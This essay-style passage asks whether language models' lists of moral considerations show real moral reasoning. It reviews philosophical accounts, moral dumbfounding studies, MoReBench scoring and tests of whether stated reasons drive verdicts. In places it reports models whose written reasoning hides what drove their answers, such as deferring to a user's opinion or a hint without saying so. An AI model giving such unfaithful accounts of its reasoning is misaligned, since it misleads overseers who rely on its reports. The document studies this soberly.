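A list does best on the last two abilities. If honesty is the only item that counts against the lie, a reader who learns that the lie is wrong can pick out the reason immediately. If six items count against an action, as in Kaleido's list for driving at the maximum speed of the road, the right reason may be among them, but the list doesn't show which one explains the verdict.

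A chat model can produce a verdict and an explanation as well as a list, so it can at least appear to have all six abilities. But the facsimile problem still applies, because one good explanation of why the promise matters could be a copy. Hills's abilities are dispositions that people have to different degrees, so evidence for them has to come from many cases, preferably including some that nobody has written about, as Haas and colleagues also recommend.

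Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's conception of it is too narrow. One of her objections is that Hills cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. Someone whose friends have often flattered her may recognise at once that this lie would be a small betrayal, yet be unable to explain why. On Sliwa's view, such a person may understand the case very well without being able to list the moral considerations. That makes the list less important as evidence, but it doesn't obviously strengthen the case that the model understands, because the model has never had the experience of being flattered by a friend.

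Hills also thinks understanding matters because a good person should be "her own moral compass", without relying on what others tell her. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* argues that grasping reasons is not enough to make someone her own moral compass. If so, a model could have all six abilities and still lack part of what people admire in someone with good moral judgement.

### Lazar's account of competence

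In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Seth Lazar is considerably more optimistic about models than May is. He defines *normative competence* as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and treats moral competence as one kind of it. He separates *analytical* competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from *practical* competence, the disposition to act on them. A person can have one without the other. They may know that they should be frank with the friend and lie anyway, or be frank by habit without understanding why it matters. A labelled list is evidence only of analytical competence, and mostly of recognising reasons rather than understanding them.

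Lazar asks whether a model's response to a moral dilemma is *reasonable*, meaning that it falls within a socially acceptable range and that the reasoning behind it is good. He doesn't assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers. This improves on tests that reward a model for guessing the majority verdict. It also makes Hills's account easier to apply, because a tester can look for a good reason without first establishing that it is the only correct one. But it doesn't solve the facsimile problem, since a copied answer can be reasonable too.

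His better answer to that problem is to look at many responses together. He divides moral competence into *local* competence, which is reasoning well about one case, and *global* competence, which is reasoning about many cases in a way that fits together. Global competence has three parts:

- *consistency*, or giving the same answer to the same question;
- *robustness*, or giving the same answer when only irrelevant details change;
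- *coherence*, or giving answers to different cases that make sense as a whole.

Lazar concedes that current models can easily produce an ad hoc justification for any side of a question. But if a model has to be coherent, its justification in one case limits the justifications it can give in others. Suppose it defends lying about the haircut on the grounds that feelings matter more than candour on trivial subjects. It should then also defend lying about a disappointing dinner, or explain how the two cases differ. A model that copied each justification separately would have trouble staying consistent across hundreds of cases.

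Lazar agrees with Haas's group on much of what a good test would involve, but they disagree more about what models have already shown. Lazar thinks, partly because of his own experiments, that the best models probably reason about morality more skilfully than the median human. But he still considers it an open question whether they act for the right reasons, which is the question the distinction between performance and competence was meant to raise.

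Once a model passes every test of this kind, it is unclear what "imitation" can mean. In their slides, Moore and Gottlieb quote a student who asks when, if ever, a sufficiently convincing simulation of moral reasoning can be meaningfully distinguished from moral competence. If competence is an ability, a system that responds correctly to relevant changes in any case put to it seems to have that ability, however it was acquired. Critics can avoid this conclusion by requiring something besides the ability. Freire and colleagues note that if people reserve moral competence for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. That position is coherent, but it means that no test of a model's lists or arguments could settle whether the model is morally competent.

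### Learning from other people's words

Another reply is that learning by association is no reason to deny competence, because people may acquire moral concepts the same way. Children hear adults call some acts cruel and others fair long before they can define either word. In Ross's account of moral learning, people start with particular promises and only later reach a general principle. Lazar thinks models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from predicting the next word in large amounts of text, though he finds this puzzling because the text contains a great deal of bad moral reasoning.

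Freire and colleagues review several ideas that support the reply. In *distributional semantics*, a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. In *conceptual role semantics*, a concept's meaning depends on the inferences it supports. For example, classifying something as a dog supports the inference that it is an animal. Likewise, part of knowing what a promise is would be inferring that there is normally a reason to keep it. A label such as "fidelity supports the act" records such an inference.

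Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its predicted moves changed. This is direct evidence against the argument that a system trained to predict sequences can learn only their surface patterns. It is much weaker evidence about morality, because Othello has a small board and exact rules, and nobody has a comparably exact description of the moral considerations raised by a friend's lie.

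The main objection comes from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A highly intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two people stranded on separate islands, learns to predict them, and then impersonates one of the two. It can carry on an ordinary conversation, but it fails when a good reply depends on connecting words to circumstances it could never observe. A model might similarly write well about hurt feelings in general but miss what would hurt a particular friend. Freire and colleagues add that finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it, or uses it appropriately.

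The reply refutes the simplest version of the imitation view, that a model cannot reason because of how it was trained. But it shows only that moral understanding could arise from such training, so someone still has to find out whether it has.

### How often people's own reasons come afterwards

In Moore and Gottlieb's slides, another student asks whether people could pass the tests that Haas and colleagues set for models. There is a good deal of evidence that they often couldn't. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for supporting reasons afterwards, like a lawyer defending a client. He allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement or change their minds by private reflection, but he thought both were rare. He thought other people's arguments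 have more influence, largely because they trigger new intuitions.

Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn this immediately. In an unpublished study from 2000 by Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, an interviewer asked 30 students about this story and others like it, and challenged each reason they gave. When students mentioned the danger of inbreeding, for instance, the interviewer pointed out the contraception. Many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*.

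Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman doubted this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that participants tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, even though they were told it was. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings is likely to damage their relationship has a good reason to condemn it, and still has that reason when an interviewer insists that no harm occurred. In an interview study with 53 participants, hardly any counted as dumbfounded once the researchers took such beliefs into account.

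Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that endorsing a reason when a researcher offers it is different from having based a judgment on it. The same point applies to a model's list, or to a person who reads one and agrees with every item. Royzman and colleagues show that people's condemnation could be reasonable, but not how often their reasons came before their judgment.

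A Swedish experiment gives more direct evidence that people can defend views they did not hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some participants rated general principles, while others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page of the questionnaire, a hidden slip of paper carrying two of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning beside their unchanged ratings. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers.

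Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Their arguments cannot have produced the original ratings. Perhaps some participants had weak opinions and sensibly trusted the form as a record of them. Even so, the experiment shows that people can give sincere and intelligible reasons for a position they did not reach through those reasons, or never reached at all.

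Other experiments suggest that reasoning can do more than this. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave participants either a strong or a weak argument in defence of Julie and Mark. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception had made irrelevant here. The weak one was that their having sex would increase the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to wait two minutes before judging the act, while others answered straight away. The strong argument led to more lenient judgements than the weak one among those who waited, but the quality of the argument made little difference among those who answered immediately.

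In another experiment in the same paper, people who first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Solving the puzzles seems to have encouraged reflection, though a change in verdict after reflection is not necessarily an improvement. The experiment with the two arguments is more relevant because people's verdicts depended on how good the argument was. But it is one experiment about one unusual story, so it shows that reflection can affect moral judgement, but not that it often does.

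Intuitive judgements can still be reasoned in some sense. Guzmán and colleagues found that people's intuitive trade-offs between conflicting moral values can be quite orderly. Few ordinary judgements would count as competent if people had to write down the considerations first and then derive each verdict from them. A more plausible requirement is that the person would change the judgement if she learned that the reason for it was false or irrelevant. Someone may decide instantly not to lie to the friend and think of the promise only afterwards, but still change her mind when the friend says she would rather have reassurance.

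Models should meet that same requirement, but no stricter one. A person who defends a reversed answer on a clipboard is not reasoning well, and neither is a model that does the equivalent, so human failures don't count in a model's favour. Lazar also points out that although people's judgements often fail to fit together, other people can hold them to account, both informally and through institutions. The friend who discovers that she was flattered can remind the flatterer of the promise next time. Lazar thinks AI systems might have something equivalent, but that human limitations shouldn't set the standard for them.

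## Whether a good list is evidence of good reasoning

If a friend facing a hard choice lists everything that matters, most people will assume she has thought about it carefully. That assumption is reasonable only if people who reason badly tend to produce worse lists. The same is true of models, and researchers can test whether a model's lists reflect how well it reasons by comparing them with its full analyses of the same dilemmas.

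Most of the evaluations in the 69 papers that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed focus on verdicts, so they don't help determine whether a good list is evidence of good reasoning. Tests that score the content of a written analysis are more useful.

### How MoReBench scores an analysis

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an analysis. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, and a second expert reviewed each one. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, with at least 20 for each dilemma. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it has to decide what to do itself. The published results use 500 of the dilemmas.

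One dilemma concerns a climbing expedition in the Himalayas. The team hopes to collect data that could improve treatments for lack of oxygen, but Alex, its most reliable climber, has early signs of altitude sickness. The leader has a few minutes to decide whether to go on. The rubric has 20 criteria, with weights from −3 to +3. Stating a clear conclusion is worth +3, and considering that turning back would put the grant funding at risk is worth +2. Recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague has a weight of −3, so a response gains by not doing it. The score is

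100 × (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative criteria avoided) / (sizes of all the weights)

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether each response meets each criterion. On 7,176 test judgements, it agreed with an expert slightly more than a second expert did, so its errors are probably not the main problem with the scores.

Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions. The table gives the average scores of 14 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A *thinking trace* is the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, though for some commercial models only a summary is available.

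| Dimension | What it is meant to test | Share of criteria | Final response | Thinking trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | finding the relevant considerations and assumptions | 39% | 68.9 | 52.7 |
| Clear process | reasoning systematically and with support | 13% | 72.1 | 53.6 |
| Logical process | giving considerations weights and explaining how they interact | 24% | 64.9 | 47.9 |
| Helpful outcome | clarifying the options and what they involve | 16% | 73.0 | 50.1 |
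| Harmless outcome | avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 85.1 | 81.1 |

Comparing the "identifying" and "logical process" scores should show whether models are better at finding considerations than at weighing them. In their final responses, all 14 models scored higher on identifying, by about 3 to 6 points. But the two scores have a correlation of 0.99 across the models, calculated from the published averages. The models that find the most considerations may also be the best at weighing them, or the two dimensions may measure nearly the same thing.

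The Himalayan rubric suggests the second explanation. A response can meet each of the seven criteria for logical process by mentioning a single point, such as the lost funding or the burden of caring for Alex if the illness gets worse. None requires judging which point matters more. The rubric puts its only criterion about weighing competing values under identifying, and the one about justifying the conclusion under helpful outcome.

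The weights in this rubric add up to 51, ignoring their signs. Suppose that one response mentions every consideration in the rubric but compares nothing and reaches no conclusion. It loses 11 of the 51 points and scores 78 out of 100, slightly above the highest average among the 14 models (77.6). A second response compares only the value of the research with Alex's safety, and gives a good argument for turning back. It loses 24 points and scores 53. Other rubrics may require more weighing than this one, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a response weighed any considerations against each other.

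Longer responses also have more chances to meet criteria. Chiu and colleagues therefore publish a second score, which divides the first by the model's average response length in thousands of characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.3 on the ordinary measure and Claude Opus 4.1 scores 65.5, but Gemini's responses are nearly three times as long. After the correction, Claude leads by 28.8 to 12.2, so the order of the two models depends on how one treats length. This correction seems too severe, though, since it treats a response that earns the same score in half the space as twice as good.

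To check the rubrics, experts wrote analyses of 30 dilemmas at three levels of quality, and the scores distinguished the levels. This is some evidence that coverage and quality go together, but the experts were told to ignore important considerations in the weak analyses and to cover all of them in the strong ones, so the difference in coverage was built in. Strong analyses in favour of one option scored 0.53, and those by other experts in favour of the opposite option scored 0.55, so the rubrics don't favour a particular verdict, as intended. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, arguments of about 500 words by people trained in moral philosophy scored well below the average model's 72. The models usually wrote more, and it would be odd to conclude from the gap in scores that they reasoned better.

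### Giving models the experts' task

Zhu and Lazar thought that low scores on MoReBench were due more to the task than to the models. The experts had written lists of criteria, while the models had written open-ended analyses, and even a good analysis rarely includes every relevant consideration. In June 2026 they published an experiment in which each model instead wrote a list of at least 20 criteria for each of 100 dilemmas. The same judge then checked, for each expert criterion, whether any item on the model's list made the same point.

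| Model | Expert criteria captured by its list | Score of its open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four are small models, with three to eight billion parameters. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations, the first two of their four abilities. The lists are fairly good evidence for this, because a model that couldn't recognise what matters in a dilemma would be unlikely to match most of an expert's points.

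The lists are much weaker evidence of anything beyond those two abilities, and they give little indication of which models had the better analyses. Mistral 7B's lists captured only 2.3 points less than GPT-5.4's, but its analyses scored 14.1 points lower. Mistral's lists captured slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet Gemini's analyses scored 18 points higher.

Zhu and Lazar attribute the difference to models having more moral knowledge than they show in open-ended answers. They accept that writing a rubric demonstrates knowledge, and that organising a reasonable analysis is a different ability. If so, a small model might write a much better analysis with different training or a better prompt, but its list doesn't show whether it can. The second column also measures coverage, so some of the 14-point difference may come from omissions in Mistral's analyses rather than mistakes in its reasoning.

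### Longer lists and looser matches

The score in this experiment measures *recall*, the share of the experts' points that the model found, but not *precision*, the share of the model's points that belong on the list. Adding items to a list can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. In a similar sample of 100 dilemmas, the experts wrote about 23 criteria per dilemma, while GPT-5.4 wrote 36 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 28. Length can't fully explain the models' scores, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote about 23 and still did well.

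In the test that accompanies *Position*, the 2026 paper that discusses Snoswell's survey, models that listed too many moral norms did lose precision. This seems the right way to score a list, given that Zhu and Lazar themselves say moral reasoning isn't about listing as many considerations as possible. They say this to defend models whose analyses leave things out, but it applies equally to models that get credit for including everything.

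Vague items may inflate the scores too. "Considers the effects on everyone involved" could match several expert criteria at once, and it fits almost any dilemma. Researchers could measure this by comparing each expert rubric with a model's list for an unrelated dilemma. If the unrelated list matched 40 per cent of the criteria, for example, a score of 86 would be less impressive.

A second comparison by Zhu and Lazar shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as the same point. They used embeddings, as Kaleido's duplicate filter does, to look for close matches between expert and model criteria in all 500 dilemmas. Only 54 per cent of the experts' points had one, far below the earlier 84 or 89 per cent. They warn that embeddings can miss a point put in different words, so 54 per cent is probably too low.

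They also counted the points that only one side made, in 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts. Across eleven models, they found 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the experts made, a ratio of 2.26 to one. Nearly 60 per cent of the models' extra points concern how to reason or present an answer, such as admitting uncertainty or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. Without points of this kind, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to one. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of them may not be substantive moral considerations.

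Totals like these can also hide differences in what a point contributes. In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4 listed the journalist's possible bias as a lifelong fan, which the expert left out, but omitted the expert's point that another journalist would probably write the feature anyway. Both points are good, and each adds one to the total, but the expert's is what Dancy would call an attenuator, because it weakens a reason for refusing without being a reason for writing the feature.

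### Rewriting the criteria

Another explanation for the low scores, according to Zhu and Lazar, is that many of the experts' criteria were too demanding. They compared 5,181 pairs of expert and model criteria that made the same or a similar point, scoring the same responses against both. The responses met the models' criteria 89.4 per cent of the time and the experts' 81.4 per cent.

Some of the experts' criteria seem unreasonably strict. In a dilemma about a student who wants to take a German shepherd to college, a response got credit for considering whether a dormitory suited the dog, but not for "honestly" assessing whether it was suitable and humane. But in other pairs of criteria, the stricter wording requires something closer to reasoning. When a research leader has to decide whether to retract a paper, the model's criterion only requires the response to acknowledge the legal risks,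 while the expert's requires it to explain how those risks affect the reasoning. The response met the first and failed the second, and that difference matters more here than the fact that both criteria concern legal risks.

Under MoReBench's instructions, criteria should reflect what most good responses would include, not one particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 dilemmas against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Nearly all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria. For three of the larger models, the average score rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and hardly changed on the rest.

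How many criteria needed rewriting depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that checked a sample, and all three agreed that a criterion was too narrow in only 24 per cent of cases. One criterion required the response to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options, which seems fairer. Another criterion concerned the bad precedent of habitually ignoring the therapist's advice. Its replacement covers the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating, but omits the precedent.

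After the rewrite, small and large models scored almost the same. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5, Gemma 3 4B 89.0 and GPT-5.4 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that small models can organise moral considerations very well once the criteria stop requiring particular arguments. They also think it supports the claim that models can weigh conflicting considerations, which is the third ability they describe. The scores may instead be close because the new criteria are so general that any competent essay meets them. If models meet 96 per cent of a set of criteria, those criteria can't distinguish much between them.

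Both readings could be partly right, and the scores don't show how much of each is true. These small models were already at the level of the large ones before the rewrite, so the rewrite did not bring them up to it. Qwen 3.5 9B had scored 72.4, the fourth-highest of the 13, and Gemma 3 4B had scored 69.7, just below GPT-5.4's 70.2. Zhu and Lazar did not rescore the models that had lagged behind, which were Mistral 7B, the two small Llamas and Qwen 2.5 7B.

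Rescoring them would help, as would applying the new criteria to the deliberately weak essays from the MoReBench experts. If those essays also scored close to 90, the rewritten rubrics would no longer separate good analyses from bad ones. If they scored 50, Zhu and Lazar's reading would look much stronger.

### What a yes or no can show about weighing

The judge is instructed only to decide whether a response meets a criterion and answer yes or no. This works well for checking whether an analysis mentions a consideration, but weighing is harder to check this way. In the haircut case, a model could write that it had weighed honesty against the friend's feelings and decided to lie. A judge might reasonably answer yes to "weighs honesty against feelings", although the sentence gives no reason for the result. A judge with a single response can't find out whether the model weighed anything, because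 that would require changing how much honesty matters, for example by adding the promise of frankness, and seeing whether the verdict could change.

Zhu and Lazar scored one response about the retracted paper on two related criteria. The judge decided that the response explained how competing considerations weigh against each other, rather than simply listing them, but did not show how its conclusion followed from them. It is unclear from these two answers whether the judge made a mistake or the response compared the considerations and then reached its conclusion some other way.

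MoReBench also scores each criterion separately and adds up the results using fixed weights, so it is an additive model of good reasoning and has the weakness that Kagan identified. Two arguments might each deserve credit alone but contradict each other in the same analysis. The total score won't reflect the contradiction unless an expert happened to write a criterion for it.

Zhu and Lazar recognise much of this. They say rubrics don't provide the checks for logical fallacies and coherence needed to test their fourth ability, making a recommendation that coheres with the weighing. They also limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and explicit analysis, and say it doesn't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Within those limits, they have a good case that MoReBench's original scores understated what models know. Their claim that models can weigh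 considerations has much less support.

### Finding the considerations in a messier case

Even the evidence about finding considerations comes from cases that make finding them fairly easy. Written dilemmas usually leave out most of what doesn't matter, and words like "steal" and "lie" indicate what does. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on this help. They asked six models, all older than the leading ones in Zhu and Lazar's experiments, to identify the morally relevant features of a case, give them weights adding up to 100, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help.

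In the first experiment, the models and members of the public responded to 12 cases from published collections. Nearly 600 other people, who were not experts, then compared pairs of responses. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They also added responses by professional philosophers. The table gives statistical estimates of how often an assessor would prefer each model's choice of relevant features to a member of the public's. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

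| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did worse than people on the published cases, but three did worse on the new ones. This suggests that a model's good list can depend a lot on the work of whoever described the case. But the differences are modest, and the irrelevant details may not explain all of them, because the two experiments also used different cases, respondents and assessors. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would be an example of the facsimile problem.

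The comparison also favoured people somewhat, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each case but took the first response from each model. The assessors didn't rate the philosophers' responses above those of other people. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday cases like these, or untrained assessors may not notice when it does.

The experiments may already be out of date. Kilov's six models date from early 2025 or before, and Lazar, who took part in the research, recommends judging what models can do by the most capable ones, with reasoning enabled. Newer models have done well on MoReBench, and Zhu and Lazar's tests included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but MoReBench doesn't bury its facts the way Kilov's experiments do. Even a model that can ignore irrelevant details when making a list might not ignore them when reaching a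 verdict. Andrew Shaw and colleagues found that such details can still affect verdicts.

Kilov and colleagues scored the choice of features separately from the conclusion, and the models with the best lists were not the ones with the best conclusions. In the first experiment, four models beat people at identifying the relevant features, but the only model that beat people at forming a clear overall conclusion was Llama 3.3, which was no better than people at identifying features. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for identifying features, but its conclusions were not significantly worse than those of members of the public. The researchers did not design the study to measure how these abilities relate, and 12 cases are too few to establish it.

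## Whether the listed considerations produce the verdict

The best lists in Kilov's experiments didn't come with the best conclusions, possibly because models don't use their lists when they reach a verdict. A model might list honesty as a reason against lying and then advise against lying on some other basis. A tester can check for this by changing the list and seeing whether the verdict changes too.

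### The strike-out test

The tester starts with a description of a case and the model's own list of considerations. They strike one consideration from the list, leave the description as it was, and ask for a verdict straight after the edited list. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester repeats this many times and compares how often the verdict appears:

effect of striking out c = P(verdict | case, full list) − P(verdict | case, list without c)

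In another version, the tester keeps the consideration but reverses its label.

Suppose two models advise someone who promised to be frank with a friend and is then asked about the friend's haircut. Both models list the promise and honesty as reasons not to lie, and the friend's feelings as a reason to lie. The table gives invented figures for how often each model advises against lying.

| What the tester does | Model A | Model B |
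|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rewords the promise on the list | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Strikes the promise from the list | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Labels the promise as supporting the lie | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Removes the promise from the case and asks for a new list | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For model A, deleting the promise has an effect of 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The rewording is a control, since any edit might slightly change a model's answers. With 100 runs per row, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.12, so an effect of 0.25 is unlikely to be due to chance, but one of 0.05 could easily be.

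Deleting the promise from model B's list hardly changes its verdict, so that entry apparently doesn't help to produce the verdict. Model B still takes the promise into account, because its verdict changes as much as model A's when the promise is removed from the case itself. The tests that Haas and colleagues propose change the case in this way, so they can show that a model is sensitive to the facts, but not that it relies on the considerations it has written down.

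Passing the strike-out test isn't enough to show that a model is reasoning. Kaleido's decision rule is guaranteed to pass because it adds up the items on the list. A program that counted the items on each side would pass too, even if every item was nonsense. Reversing a label is also hard to interpret, since anyone who reads that a promise of frankness supports lying should suspect that the label is wrong. Model A's drop to 0.35 shows that it relies on its list, but also that it accepts an absurd label.

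The four views of lists lead to different expectations about what happens when a consideration is removed. Ross thought a verdict should follow the fullest reflection on the considerations, so if a model reasons as he described, its verdict should shift a lot when a serious consideration is removed and only a little when a trivial one is. The size of the shift couldn't be predicted from the labels. Critics of checklists would expect something off the list to settle the hard conflicts, so removing items there would have little effect or an erratic one. A particularist would expect the effect of one item to depend on the others. With the extorted promise, for example, removing the threat should strengthen the case for the Sunday walk only if the promise is also on the list.

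The strongest evidence for the imitation view would be a model whose verdicts didn't depend on its list, or changed as much when an irrelevant item was removed as when a relevant one was. Verdicts that changed appropriately in unfamiliar cases would be evidence against the view. Model B is difficult for every view to classify, because its verdicts depend on the facts of the case but not on the list it gives.

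### When striking out a reason changes nothing

A consideration can matter even if striking it out has no effect. Suppose the friend asks about her business plan, which is hopeless. The person she asks has promised to be frank, the friend is about to invest her savings, and the bank will tell her the truth next week anyway. Any one of these considerations might be enough to rule out a lie. Imagine a model that relies on its list and advises honesty with a probability of 0.95 if the list includes at least one of the three, and 0.20 if it includes none. Striking out any one of them doesn't change the probability, but striking out all three lowers it by 0.75.

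The tester can get a fairer measure by removing all three reasons from the list and adding them back one at a time, in every possible order. Each reason comes first in a third of the orders, where it contributes 0.75, and contributes nothing in the rest. Its average contribution, which game theorists call its Shapley value, is therefore 0.25. The drawback is that there are many lists to test, since a list of eight items has 256 versions, including the full list and the empty one.

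This kind of redundancy seems to be common in models' reasoning on questions with a correct answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), researchers corrupted one step of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and estimated how much its success depended on that step. A low score meant that the model could often recover, so the step might be redundant. In a test on only ten questions, pruning the reasoning by these scores raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88.

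A list can also be accurate without producing the verdict. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines written reasoning as *faithful* when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. A model could decide because of the promise before writing anything, then correctly list the promise as its reason. Striking the promise from the list would not change the verdict, because the model had already decided. A faithful list can therefore fail the strike-out test, though a list that fails needs some other evidence in its favour. A faithful list can also contain bad reasons.

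### Swapping the whole argument

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Lanham and colleagues introduced a test related to the strike-out test in 2023. They removed steps from a model's written reasoning, or made the model answer early, to find out whether it needed that reasoning. The 2026 paper inserts errors instead, to test whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next.

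Chiu and colleagues made a much bigger change in an experiment reported in *MoReBench*, replacing a model's thinking trace with an expert's argument. They used the 30 dilemmas on which experts had written essays, and the argument supported either the option the model had chosen after its own trace or the opposite one. With GPT-oss-120b, an opposing argument changed the choice 80.7 per cent of the time and an agreeing one only 2.0 per cent. With DeepSeek R1, the figures were 92.3 and 9.6 per cent. A third model gave similar results, although the paper is inconsistent about which model it was.

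Chiu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is probably faithful in these dilemmas. Their experiment shows that text inserted in place of a model's thinking trace can have a very large effect on its choice. But the experts had to include a clear recommendation, so the models may have followed the recommendation and ignored the considerations. Deleting the recommendation and keeping the rest of the argument would help to separate the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show that a model's own trace normally produces its choice. A model could choose an option first, write a trace to match, and still switch when that trace is replaced with an argument for the other option.

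Striking considerations off a list cannot reveal one that was never on it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model answered "yes" to an everyday moral question, but "no" when the prompt included a user's opinion, which its written reasoning didn't mention. After the researchers trained the model to write reasoning from which an observer could predict its other answers, it gave reasons for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user, and answered "no". The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a broader finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mention their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

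Reading a model's reasoning carefully is a poor substitute for testing whether the listed considerations produce the verdict. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read models' moral reasoning noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented content. Their trust also depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found a mistake.

### Reasons before and after the decision

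If a model's reasons produce its verdicts, it should matter whether the model writes the reasons first. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested this with 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, sex, fitness or social status. The researchers asked the model to reason and then decide in some prompts, and to decide and then explain in others.

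Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight about duties, such as treating people equally. Samway and colleagues say that reasoning written before a decision leans towards duties, and that explanations written afterwards shift towards consequences. On average, consequences made up about 53 per cent of the reasons before a decision and 62 per cent after one. These averages support the shift, but they show that even the earlier reasoning leaned very slightly towards consequences.

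The decisions also changed. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models that reasoned first averaged 0.79, and models that decided first averaged 0.64. The dilemmas were the same, so this is evidence that writing reasons first affects the verdict. It also means that some of the later explanations were for different decisions, so the shift towards consequences can't be attributed to hindsight alone.

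Oddly, models saved the larger group more often when they wrote less about consequences. This may be partly because equality is classed as a duty in this scheme but can support saving more people. Someone who thinks a criminal's life is worth as much as a doctor's has a reason to save five criminals over one doctor. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group. The moral theory a consideration comes from is therefore a poor guide to which verdict it supports.

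The reasons models gave before deciding also correlated more strongly with their decisions than the reasons they gave afterwards did. Samway and colleagues think this makes the earlier reasoning a better guide to how models decide, but they acknowledge they can't establish causality. The correlations are based on comparisons between whole models, so they don't show that a consideration such as equality settled any particular decision.

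The pattern may be different in models trained to reason at length. Samway and colleagues compared six such models with similar ordinary models that had to reason before deciding. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning model wrote more about consequences. The largest difference was between Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. That version also saved the larger group far more often, scoring 0.87 against 0.58.

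*OMIT the Action* (2026) suggests that the order of a prompt can also affect models that are biased towards doing nothing, because reasoning that follows an early answer may rationalise that answer.

### Moral ventriloquism

A mismatch between what a model argues and what it chooses would be more direct evidence that its stated reasons don't produce its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch by giving 13 models six classic dilemmas and collecting more than 600 responses. The dilemmas included the Heinz dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife.

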